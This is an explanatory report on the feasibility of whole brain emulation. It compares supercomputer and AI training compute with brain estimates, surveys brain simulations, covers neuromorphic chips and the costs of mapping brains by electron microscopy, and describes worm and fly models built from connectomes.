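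Memory has improved more slowly than processing speed. Over two decades, the peak speed of processors grew about threefold every two years, while the speed of memory grew 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, as it stood in 2004, with El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer. El Capitan does 42,400 times as many operations a second but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5.4 petabytes would hold their human-scale model, but its processors would spend much of their time waiting for data.

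### A year of emulation and a childhood of learning

Frontier can do a little over 10^18 FLOP/s. A brain emulation that needs 10^19 would run on it about ten times slower than life, so an emulated year would take roughly a decade. A year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, and the whole run would therefore take

10^19 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but Frontier's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic, and it runs several times faster at 16 bits. On paper, that could bring the emulation close to real time. In practice, memory and communication limits would probably cancel most of the gain. A slow emulation would still be a scientific triumph, but it would be a poor route to useful AI because simulating one year of experience would take ten years.

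The calculation is much more favorable to neuroscience-inspired AI. Suppose somebody had discovered the brain's learning method and could run it at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. A childhood and youth last about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, so training for that long would take 10^24 FLOP. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a third as much.

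| Training or education | Total FLOP | Compared with the 10^24 childhood |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | about a third |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimated | 2 × 10^25 | 20 times |
| Grok 4 (2025), estimated | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times |
| Childhood at 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 | a hundredth |
| Childhood at 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 | 100 times |
| Childhood of a 10^19 FLOP/s emulation | 10^28 | 10,000 times |

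The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 come from the research group Epoch AI, because neither developer published a total. So by 2023, a developer had probably used more computing on one language model than it would take to match a brain throughout a person's upbringing, by Carlsmith's central figure.

The cost would have been manageable even earlier. Carlsmith gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for a V100, a graphics processor that cost roughly $10,000. About 1,300 of them, costing $13 million, could do 10^24 operations in three months at full speed. Real programs use perhaps a third of a chip's peak speed, so a more realistic cost is $40 million, a small part of what Europe spent on the Human Brain Project.

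The $40 million covers only one childhood. A research programme would have needed many runs, because developers reach a good design by training many bad ones, and nobody could have known in advance which theory of the cortex to fund. The total also leaves out the search for the brain's initial wiring and learning rules, which evolution had already found. A team would have had to discover these by theory or experiment, and we don't know how much computing that would have taken. The calculation still suggests that from about 2018, a team with a correct and specific theory could have afforded to run it.

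### Simulations that actually ran

Brains were simulated almost in order from largest to smallest, which suggests that hardware was not the main obstacle. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain on 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second took 50 days. Carlsmith reports that storing the connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes. To avoid storing them, Izhikevich's program regenerated them at every time step, which was possible only because the wiring was invented rather than copied from a real brain.

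IBM researchers led by Dharmendra Modha had far larger machines. Their 2009 simulation had more neurons than a cat's cortex, and in 2012 they ran 530 billion simplified neurons on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In 2013, a Japanese and German team used the K computer to simulate a network about 1% the size of the human brain. Yamazaki and colleagues later used the same machine for a model of the human cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

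Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built the human-scale model described in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). An earlier account, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), reports a run on 14,012 graphics processors. In November 2025, American and Japanese researchers presented a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The mouse model has far fewer neurons than the human-scale model but simulates each one in much more detail.

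| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per simulated second | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | 50 days | invented |
| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | about 11 minutes at one spike per neuron per second | generated from statistics on cortex |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | about 26 minutes | generated, with links between regions loosely based on a macaque's |
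| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes | random |
| Human cerebellum on K, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | about 10 minutes | generated from measured cell densities and typical reach |
| Fudan, 2022–23 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds | links between small regions estimated from scans, individual synapses invented |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | almost 10 million | 26 billion | 32 seconds | generated from databases of cell types and regional connections |

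None of these teams had a wiring map of the brain they were simulating, because no such map existed for any mammal. Scans of a living brain can show that two regions are connected, but not which of their neurons are. So even in the best-informed models, the individual connections are a guess, and an astronomical number of other arrangements would fit the same measurements.

Neuron counts made the early simulations sound more like a brain than they were. After IBM's 2009 announcement, Henry Markram publicly called the comparison with a cat a hoax, largely because the simulated neurons were single points with none of a real cell's branches. Markram had a rival project to defend, but his objection was fair. There is no reason to expect a network with as many neurons as a cat but made-up connections to behave like a cat.

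The later models did reproduce some measurements. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cerebellum model was tested on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. Its main output cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, within the range recorded in animals. Lu and colleagues tuned the Fudan model until its simulated blood-flow signals resembled those of people looking at pictures. The correlation with the real signals was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. But a brain scanner averages over huge numbers of neurons, so many different networks could have produced the same match. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model simulated the scanner's output but did not emulate a brain.

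The Fudan model is also a useful check on the estimates. It used point neurons and only about 5% of the 10^15 synapses that the roadmap assumes, yet it still ran at least 65 times slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* identifies memory and communication as the bottlenecks, ahead of arithmetic. Each processor had 16 gigabytes of memory, so the whole cluster had less than five bytes per synapse. Hardware therefore limited even very simple human-scale models.

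The mouse cortex simulation is a better test of whether computers could run a detailed brain model. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, which helped to build the model, reports that it has 86 connected regions. Each neuron is a tree of interacting compartments. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that the model ran about 32 times slower than a living mouse. According to GeekWire, the builders took their data from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. The published animation shows the cortex at rest. The model had no body to move and no task to learn, so its speed measures the computer's performance and is very little evidence of whether the model thinks like a mouse.

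According to the 2025 estimates, computers could have run a simpler mouse emulation long before that. The K computer entered full service in 2012 and could do about 11 × 10^15 FLOP/s, slightly above the 5 to 10 × 10^15 that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a whole mouse brain. It had hundreds of times the necessary memory. Slow links between its processors might have made the emulation ten or a hundred times slower, but researchers could have learned a great deal from an accurate emulation even at a hundredth of real-time speed.

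### The hardware lottery

Total computing power may be the wrong measure if the available chips suit some ideas much better than others. In the essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it fits existing hardware and software, even if it isn't the best. Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep networks flourished only after researchers started running them on graphics chips developed for video games. A network that learned to recognise cats in 2012 needed 16,000 conventional processor cores. A year later, Hooker notes, researchers managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

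Graphics chips are fast when they can apply the same operation to long rows of numbers stored side by side. Language models suit them because each layer multiplies large, full tables of numbers, and the chip can reuse a table for many pieces of text at once. In a brain, each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others, and few fire in any given millisecond. A chip simulating one must either fetch scattered numbers from memory for every spike or waste time multiplying by zero. On Hooker's argument, spiking networks may have lost partly because they were a poor fit for the available hardware.

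Engineers tested something close to this by building neuromorphic chips, which copy aspects of the brain's layout. Many keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a spike arrives. DARPA, the American defence research agency, started its SyNAPSE programme in 2008 to build such hardware at the scale of a brain. Its long-term target was a system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that used one kilowatt and took up less than two litres.

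IBM's TrueNorth chip, developed under the SyNAPSE programme and released in 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. It used only about 70 milliwatts, but reaching the programme's target for synapses would have taken roughly 400,000 chips and 27 kilowatts. TrueNorth couldn't learn on the chip. In 2016, IBM's researchers got it to classify images well by training networks with a version of backpropagation on conventional hardware and then transferring them to the chip. Modha's team dropped spikes from its next major chip, NorthPole, which runs ordinary deep networks.

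Intel's Loihi chips can change their synapses as they run. In a 2021 survey of results on Loihi, Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel found little or no benefit for conventional deep networks. For some other tasks, such as certain search and optimisation problems, spiking networks were faster and more energy-efficient than conventional methods by orders of magnitude. This is good evidence for Hooker's general point, since it shows that an algorithm can look much better on a chip that suits it. But these tasks were narrow, and nobody has reported a spiking network on Loihi that can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model.

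Size doesn't explain that failure very well. Intel's Hala Point, a spiking machine that researchers have had since 2024, combines over a thousand Loihi 2 chips and has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is many more neurons than a mouse brain has and more than half as many synapses, since a mouse brain has somewhat over 200 billion synapses, going by their typical density.

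SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester with a million small processors built to simulate spiking networks in real time, gives a more direct comparison. Graphics chips could compete with it at that task. In 2018 James Knight and Thomas Nowotny ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons, on a single V100 graphics chip. The model ran at nearly half of real-time speed, faster than SpiNNaker had run it, and graphics chips used up to 14 times less energy than SpiNNaker. Two years later, SpiNNaker's programmers got the same model running in real time.

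Hooker's defenders can reasonably reply that SpiNNaker's chips used a manufacturing process several generations older than the V100's, because enormous sales had paid for the graphics chip and SpiNNaker had no comparable funding. An early lead in the market attracts the money that makes the lead permanent. With the same investment, neuromorphic chips would surely have been much better than they were.

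Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that computing only when spikes occur would cut the computation an emulation needs by about a hundredfold, and by less in dense networks that fire often. On the roadmap's trends, ordinary progress takes 7 to 13 years to deliver a hundredfold gain. Even with ideal spiking chips, brain modellers in 2015 would have had roughly the effective computing power that ordinary chips gave them by the mid-2020s, when they still had no faithful emulation of a worm with 300 neurons.

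The lottery could have mattered more for neuroscience-inspired AI, because better chips let researchers try more ideas. A better chip in 2010 would have run spiking networks faster, but researchers would still have lacked a training method as good as backpropagation. Backpropagation depends on calculating how a small change in a connection affects the output. In a spiking network, a small change usually has no effect, because a spike either happens or doesn't. Researchers later got around this by substituting a smooth curve for the spike during training, which they could do on graphics chips.

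## Measurements of how fast and cheaply brains can be mapped

Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammal's brain, so simulations of one still rely on largely invented wiring. But in September 2026 biologists published a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. Mapping now costs less than a hundredth as much per neuron as it did for the first animal mapped, a worm, and deep learning accounts for only part of that saving.

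### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians first pump chemicals through the brain to stabilise its structure as they kill the animal. They then stain the tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes visible in an electron microscope. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish features less than about 250 nanometres apart, five times the width of the thinnest axons, the output fibres of neurons.

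There are two main ways to image brain tissue for mapping. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped a female fly's brain from 40-nanometre slices, which an earlier team had imaged by passing an electron beam through each one. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped a male fly by repeatedly scanning the surface of the tissue and shaving off 8 nanometres with an ion beam. The ion-beam method gives equally sharp images in all three directions, but it is slower and more expensive.

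Software then aligns the images and segments them, working out which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belong to the same cell. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, so even software with a very low error rate may split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one. Proofreaders look for and correct these mistakes, while other programs search for synapses.

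A "complete" map includes nearly every neuron but misses many synapses. In the male fly's map, on average, about 18% of the synapses the software detected were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. Berg and colleagues could trace both sides of only 40.1% of synaptic connections to proofread neurons. Most of the untraced sides are on tiny twigs that the software failed to attach to a cell. Dorkenwald and colleagues had the same problem but still found nearly all the connections that consist of more than nine synapses. Raising the share of receiving sites attached to a neuron from 44.7% to 50% would have required proofreading another 700,000 fragments.

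### What the images leave out

Electron microscopes show a neuron's shape but very little of its chemistry. The images don't show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels are in the membrane, so nobody can read a synapse's strength directly from them. Software can use the appearance of a fly neuron's synapses to predict the main chemical the neuron releases. People who build models from the maps usually assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses. This is risky because, as Dorkenwald and colleagues point out, an inhibitory synapse in a fly can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one.

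The fly maps also lack electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells across gaps about 2 nanometres wide. Signals that spread through the fluid between cells can't be traced either, because they don't follow a physical connection. And because mapping destroys the brain, a map records the connections at a single moment and can't show how they change as the animal learns.

Expansion microscopy could supply some of the missing chemical information. Its inventors showed in 2015 that they could embed tissue in a gel and swell it in water until a light microscope could resolve the fine detail. Light microscopes can also detect fluorescent labels attached to particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 version called LICONN, which resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Its developers traced neurons in mouse tissue while labelling excitatory synapses,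 inhibitory synapses and a gap-junction protein in astrocytes, a type of glial cell.

LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. But LICONN's developers used a standard, relatively cheap microscope, and faster optics should speed up imaging a lot.

Molecular barcodes are meant to reduce proofreading. A virus carries genes for marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Software can then match two fragments of a neuron even if the slice between them is missing. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2^25 or about 34 million possible barcodes. A human brain has more neurons than that, so some must share a barcode, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that only about 10 million would share one with a neuron they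 connect to. Getting the genes into enough cells is a bigger problem, because one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells.

Both methods are too recent to have helped an emulation project that started in 2015. Such a project would have had to rely on electron microscopes, which would have mapped the brain's wiring but recorded hardly any of its chemistry.

### The maps so far

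Sydney Brenner, John White and their colleagues at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. They combined images of several worms and traced every branch by hand, because the image-processing software of the time wasn't good enough. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, it took them over ten years to map 302 neurons.

Forty years later, the same laboratory helped lead the mapping of the male fly's central nervous system. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) notes that the map is the first of a fly in which an intact neck joins the brain to the nerve cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

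| Map | Published | Neurons | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | about 300 | over ten years for a small team |
| Part of a female fly's brain (the "hemibrain") | 2020 | about 20,000 largely whole | 50 person-years of proofreading |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 | only 104 neurons fully proofread |
| Whole female fly brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 33 person-years of proofreading |
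| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | only about 1,700 neurons fully proofread |
| Male fly's central nervous system | 2026 | 166,691 | 44 person-years of proofreading |

At 2,000 hours per person-year, proofreading took about 28 minutes per neuron for the female fly's brain, about 32 minutes for the male's nervous system, and about five hours for the hemibrain. The hemibrain figure overstates the difference because its proofreaders also worked on many neurons cut off at the edge of the sample.

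The two mammalian samples are much less complete than the fly maps. The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, an American programme meant to find ideas for machine learning in the cortex. It contains 523 million automatically detected synapses, but people have not yet corrected the software's reconstructions of most of its neurons. It covers about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human sample covers roughly a millionth of a human brain. Many axons extend beyond the imaged tissue, so the images don't show where they go.

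The method used to map the fly brain is too slow for a mouse brain. Berg and colleagues ran seven microscopes for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of fly tissue. At that rate, imaging a mouse brain would take about 46,000 microscope-years. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 20 of these microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years, or 80 microscope-years.

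### What a mouse or a human would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. They expect the price to approach $1 by 2030. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives a first idea of the cost of a larger brain:

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
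|---|---|---|
| $16,500, as for the worm | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100, as for larval zebrafish | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1, as projected for 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |

The $100 row is too optimistic for mammals. Pyramidal neurons are common in the mouse cortex and particularly difficult to proofread. A proofreader needs about 40 hours to correct just the local branches of one pyramidal neuron's axon, about 80 times as long as for a whole fly neuron. At $10 an hour for outsourced labour, that is $400 for part of one cell.

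Mammalian neurons are larger than fly neurons and have more complicated shapes, so the software has more chances to make mistakes. Each neuron also requires imaging more tissue. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but 10,000 times the brain volume, or 20 times as much tissue per neuron. Fly neurons are also easier to check, because nearly all have a recognisable counterpart in other flies. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male fly's neurons to cell types in earlier maps.

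In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading a further $7–21 billion, so proofreading made up at least 95% of the total. Such costs help explain why *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, the companion paper to the female fly map, called the mouse a "currently intractable target".

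The Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading may already be out of date. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that generates many ways of joining fragments into neurons and then evaluates which results have a plausible shape. People using it could proofread 84 times as much tissue in a given time. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the estimated cost of proofreading would fall to between $80 million and $250 million, about the same as the imaging. However, that result came from high-quality images, and a whole-brain dataset will include torn, folded and missing slices.

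A price of $1 per neuron by 2030 still looks doubtful for mammals. The price took almost 40 years to fall from $16,500 to $100, and it would have to fall by another factor of 100 in about five years. Cheaper proofreading alone can't achieve this, because the Wellcome Trust's estimate for imaging comes to $3 or $4 per mouse neuron.

Imaging is a far bigger obstacle for a human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, or 2,400 times that of a mouse. At 10 nanometres per voxel, one of the 91-beam microscopes would take

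1.2 × 10^21 voxels ÷ (2 × 10^8 voxels per second) = 6 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 190,000 years

Finishing the imaging in a decade would take 19,000 of these microscopes, and only a handful of facilities in the world have even a few of this class. At the Wellcome Trust's price per cubic millimetre, the imaging would cost $480–720 billion.

The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of all the world's digital storage in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues report a compression method that makes such images 128 times smaller without harming the reconstruction. That would leave about 16 to 22 exabytes, which a few very large data centres could hold.

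Using older methods, reviewers spent over 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron in the human cortex sample. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. Even with an 84-fold improvement, it would take 3.6 billion hours, or 1.8 million person-years. Mapping a human brain therefore requires much cheaper microscopes as well as software that makes almost no mistakes.

### How much deep learning contributed

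By the early 2010s, microscopes were producing images faster than people could analyse them. *Large-Scale Automatic Reconstruction of Neuronal Processes from Electron Microscopy Images* (2013) reported that the data sets were already too large to analyse by hand, and presented a program that traced neurons for people to correct. *Focused Proofreading* (2014) directed people to the parts of the segmentation that mattered most to the wiring diagram, and its best estimate of the speedup was three- to fivefold.

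Researchers had been training software to segment brain images since at least 2009. But when Google researchers introduced their method in *Flood-Filling Networks* (2016), people still did most of the tracing by hand, and even the best deep learning systems made too many errors to run without human help.

Most earlier networks estimated whether a membrane separated each voxel from its neighbours, and a second program then grouped the voxels into cells. A flood-filling network starts from a point inside one neuron, predicts which nearby voxels belong to the same cell, moves to the edge of the region it has filled and repeats this until it can go no further. According to *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019), the same network can also join the resulting pieces.

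Flood-filling networks, invented at Google, segmented both the hemibrain and the male fly. But the female fly's brain took fewer hours per neuron than either, and Dorkenwald and colleagues segmented it with the older boundary method, which needs less computing. They used another neural network to align the images. So mapping a fly depended on deep learning, but not on flood-filling networks in particular.

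Brain mapping also depended on the same family of chips as language models. *Superhuman Accuracy on the SNEMI3D Connectomics Challenge* (2017) describes a boundary-detecting network that beat human accuracy on a standard segmentation test. The team ran it on the Titan X Pascal, a graphics card that Nvidia had given them early access to. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on the V100, from Nvidia's next generation of graphics chips.

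We can estimate what the female fly's brain would have cost without deep learning, because people had traced some neurons by hand in the same set of images. Zanichelli and colleagues give an average of 11.2 hours per neuron for that work. For the whole brain, this comes to

139,255 neurons × 11.2 hours ≈ 1.56 million hours ≈ 780 person-years

The proofreaders took 33 person-years, so deep learning reduced the labour about 24-fold. If software from 2014 could have made hand tracing three to five times faster, the work would have taken 160 to 260 person-years, and deep learning would have reduced the labour only five- to eightfold. Both estimates of the reduction are probably too low, since neural networks also aligned the images and found the synapses.

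Deep learning had a smaller effect on the price per neuron. If a zebrafish neuron takes as long to trace by hand as a fly neuron, hand tracing would add nearly 11 hours of work, which costs about $110 at $10 an hour, or $540 at $50 an hour for trained biologists. The price of a neuron would then rise from $100 to roughly $210 to $640. On these assumptions, deep learning cut the price by a factor of two to six, out of a 165-fold fall since the worm's brain was mapped. Better microscopes, digital tools and cheaper labour must account for most of the rest.

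A rich funder could therefore have mapped a fly brain without deep learning. Even 780 person-years is only about 150 people working for five years, at a cost of $16–78 million, a small fraction of the Human Brain Project's budget. The images were harder to get early, because the team that took them didn't release them until 2018.

For a mouse, though, applying the same 24-fold ratio to the Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7–21 billion, which already assumed automatic tracing, suggests that the labour without deep learning would cost about $170–500 billion. Allowing for the older software lowers this to $33–170 billion. These figures are crude, since nobody has traced enough whole mouse neurons by hand to know the real ratio, but even the lowest is more than 30 times the budget of the Human Brain Project.

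Zeiss was already making a microscope with 61 beams in 2015, and a few hundred million dollars in extra funding might have produced images of a whole mouse brain by the early 2020s, if technicians had learned to slice something that large without losing tissue. Researchers would then have had to wait for software that could read the images at a reasonable price. Flood-filling networks appeared a year before the transformer, but the cheaper PATHFINDER came eight years after it, when language models were already in general use.

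## Experiments that turn worm and fly wiring maps into working models

A wiring map is useful for whole brain emulation only if somebody can turn it into a model that works like the animal. Nobody has faithfully emulated the roundworm *C. elegans*, though it should be the easiest case. It has about 300 neurons, biologists published its map in 1986, and an ordinary laptop can run a point neuron model of that size. Models built from the much newer fly maps have made some very good predictions about particular circuits.

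### Forty years with the worm's map

In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working at MIT on simulating the worm's nervous system, expected to finish in two or three years. According to the forum post *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, Dalrymple put the chance of a complete functional simulation at 76% by June 2014 and 99.8% by the start of 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reported that the problem was still open.

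The forecast was badly wrong, but the plan behind it was sensible. Dalrymple wanted to use optogenetics, then a new way of controlling neurons with light, to disturb the brains of living worms thousands of times and see how they responded. He later abandoned the project.

OpenWorm, an international open-source project, relied largely on data from dead worms. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) described its software, which joins models of neurons to a physical simulation of the worm's soft body. In 2015 Stephen Larson, one of the project's leaders, told CNN that it was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be. According to OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its virtual worm now crawls, using 302 neurons and 95 muscles, and the team has checked its movements against those of real worms. Real worms also find food and mates, avoid toxins and lay eggs.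 The project's roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) plans a complete organism of 959 cells, but most of that work has yet to be done.

Lei Ma's team in Beijing published a more detailed model, BAAIWorm, in December 2024, as announced in the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. It divides each neuron into compartments, and the team used recordings of real worms to set the network's activity. The simulated brain and body continually affect each other, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive substance much as a real one does. But the model has only 136 neurons, or 45% of the worm's total, and Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90%. They also scored published models of several animals on ten aspects of realism, and none did well on all ten.

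### What the worm's wiring failed to predict

A four-person team at Princeton eventually ran an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had wanted (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). They bred worms whose neurons fired in response to light and glowed when active. They held 113 worms still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others in the head. They got data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

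The team then simulated the same experiment using the wiring map. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and used gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Neurons that should have responded strongly did respond more than the others on average. To score the predictions across all pairs, the team used

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average response)

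A perfect model scores 1, and somebody who guesses the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based model scored below 0.

Randi and colleagues tested whether the model had the right connections but the wrong strengths. They fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, without adding any connections that the map lacked. The model's agreement with those measurements improved but was still poor.

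The map omitted communication outside synapses. Many neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a suitable receptor. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the signals matched the wiring somewhat better. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, but it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, it should hardly have affected. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only in this way, sometimes in less than a second.

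These results support the view that missing knowledge held emulation back. A model based on the measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than any wiring-based model the team tried. The researchers achieved this by measuring how neurons affect one another, without having to work out what the circuits were for, so lack of data describes the problem at least as well as lack of understanding.

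One weakness of the atlas is that the engineered worms moved at no more than a fifth of normal speed, so their brains may not have worked quite normally either. Neuropeptides may also matter less for fast signalling in large brains, where they have further to drift. Researchers are already using the atlas to check new models, such as the one in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), which covers a small group of movement-related neurons.

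With more money, Dalrymple's project might have produced something like the atlas several years earlier. That would have given neuroscientists a better model of a worm, but most of the work needed to emulate a human brain would have remained.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The copying approach has had its best results in the fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female fly's map into a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. When a neuron fires, the input to each neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts for every excitatory synapse between them, or falls by the same amount for every inhibitory one. The input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fires once its voltage has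 risen 7 millivolts above rest. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

Every neuron in the model has the same properties, which is certainly not true of real flies. The researchers took nearly all the values from earlier work and adjusted only the 0.275 to make the model fit.

The researchers mainly tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron named MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

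For a broader test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 in the top row are more impressive, since 11 types chosen at random would probably have included only one or two that produced extension. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct, but the figure drops to 84% without this experiment.

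The model also led to a discovery about a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which had seemed to attract flies to low levels of salt. It predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, but not when the sugar is strong enough. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions.

Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so an inhibitory neuron often has no activity to suppress. This probably explains why the model was wrong about Phantom, an inhibitory cell type that makes real flies extend the proboscis. It was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, as many of the worm's signals do. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total. The experiment is therefore good evidence about short paths from the senses to the muscles, but very little evidence about what the rest of the brain does.

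### Adding a task to the wiring

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. It covers 64 cell types in the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers for response times, resting voltages and synapse strengths. The team used backpropagation to adjust these numbers until the network could detect motion in video clips. They trained 50 versions without using any recordings of real neurons.

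They then compared the trained networks with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when a scene gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. The networks' median prediction of this preference was correct for all 32 cell types where it was known, and the best network predicted 30 correctly. The networks also identified the fly's main motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells.

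The perfect score depended less on training than it seems to. Networks with the correct wiring but random values also predicted the brightness preferences accurately, although they did badly on the direction of motion. Networks trained without the detailed wiring, using only which types of cell were connected, predicted real activity poorly. Accurate predictions about motion required both the detailed map and the knowledge that these circuits detect motion.

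The map and the task together did not fully determine how every cell type would respond. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the 50 networks, which had an average error of 5.297 on the motion task. In others it responded to downward motion (average error 5.316) or had no preference (5.357). The average error was therefore less than 0.4% higher when T4c responded to the opposite direction.

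The method should work best where each neuron connects to only a few others. Lappalainen and colleagues tried to recover the activity of artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, knowing only which units were connected. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. This is encouraging because brains are sparsely connected. Extending the method to the rest of the brain faces a bigger difficulty, because researchers can't train a model of a circuit on its task until they know what the task is.

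### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Philip Shiu now works at the company. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team joined his brain model and the visual model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

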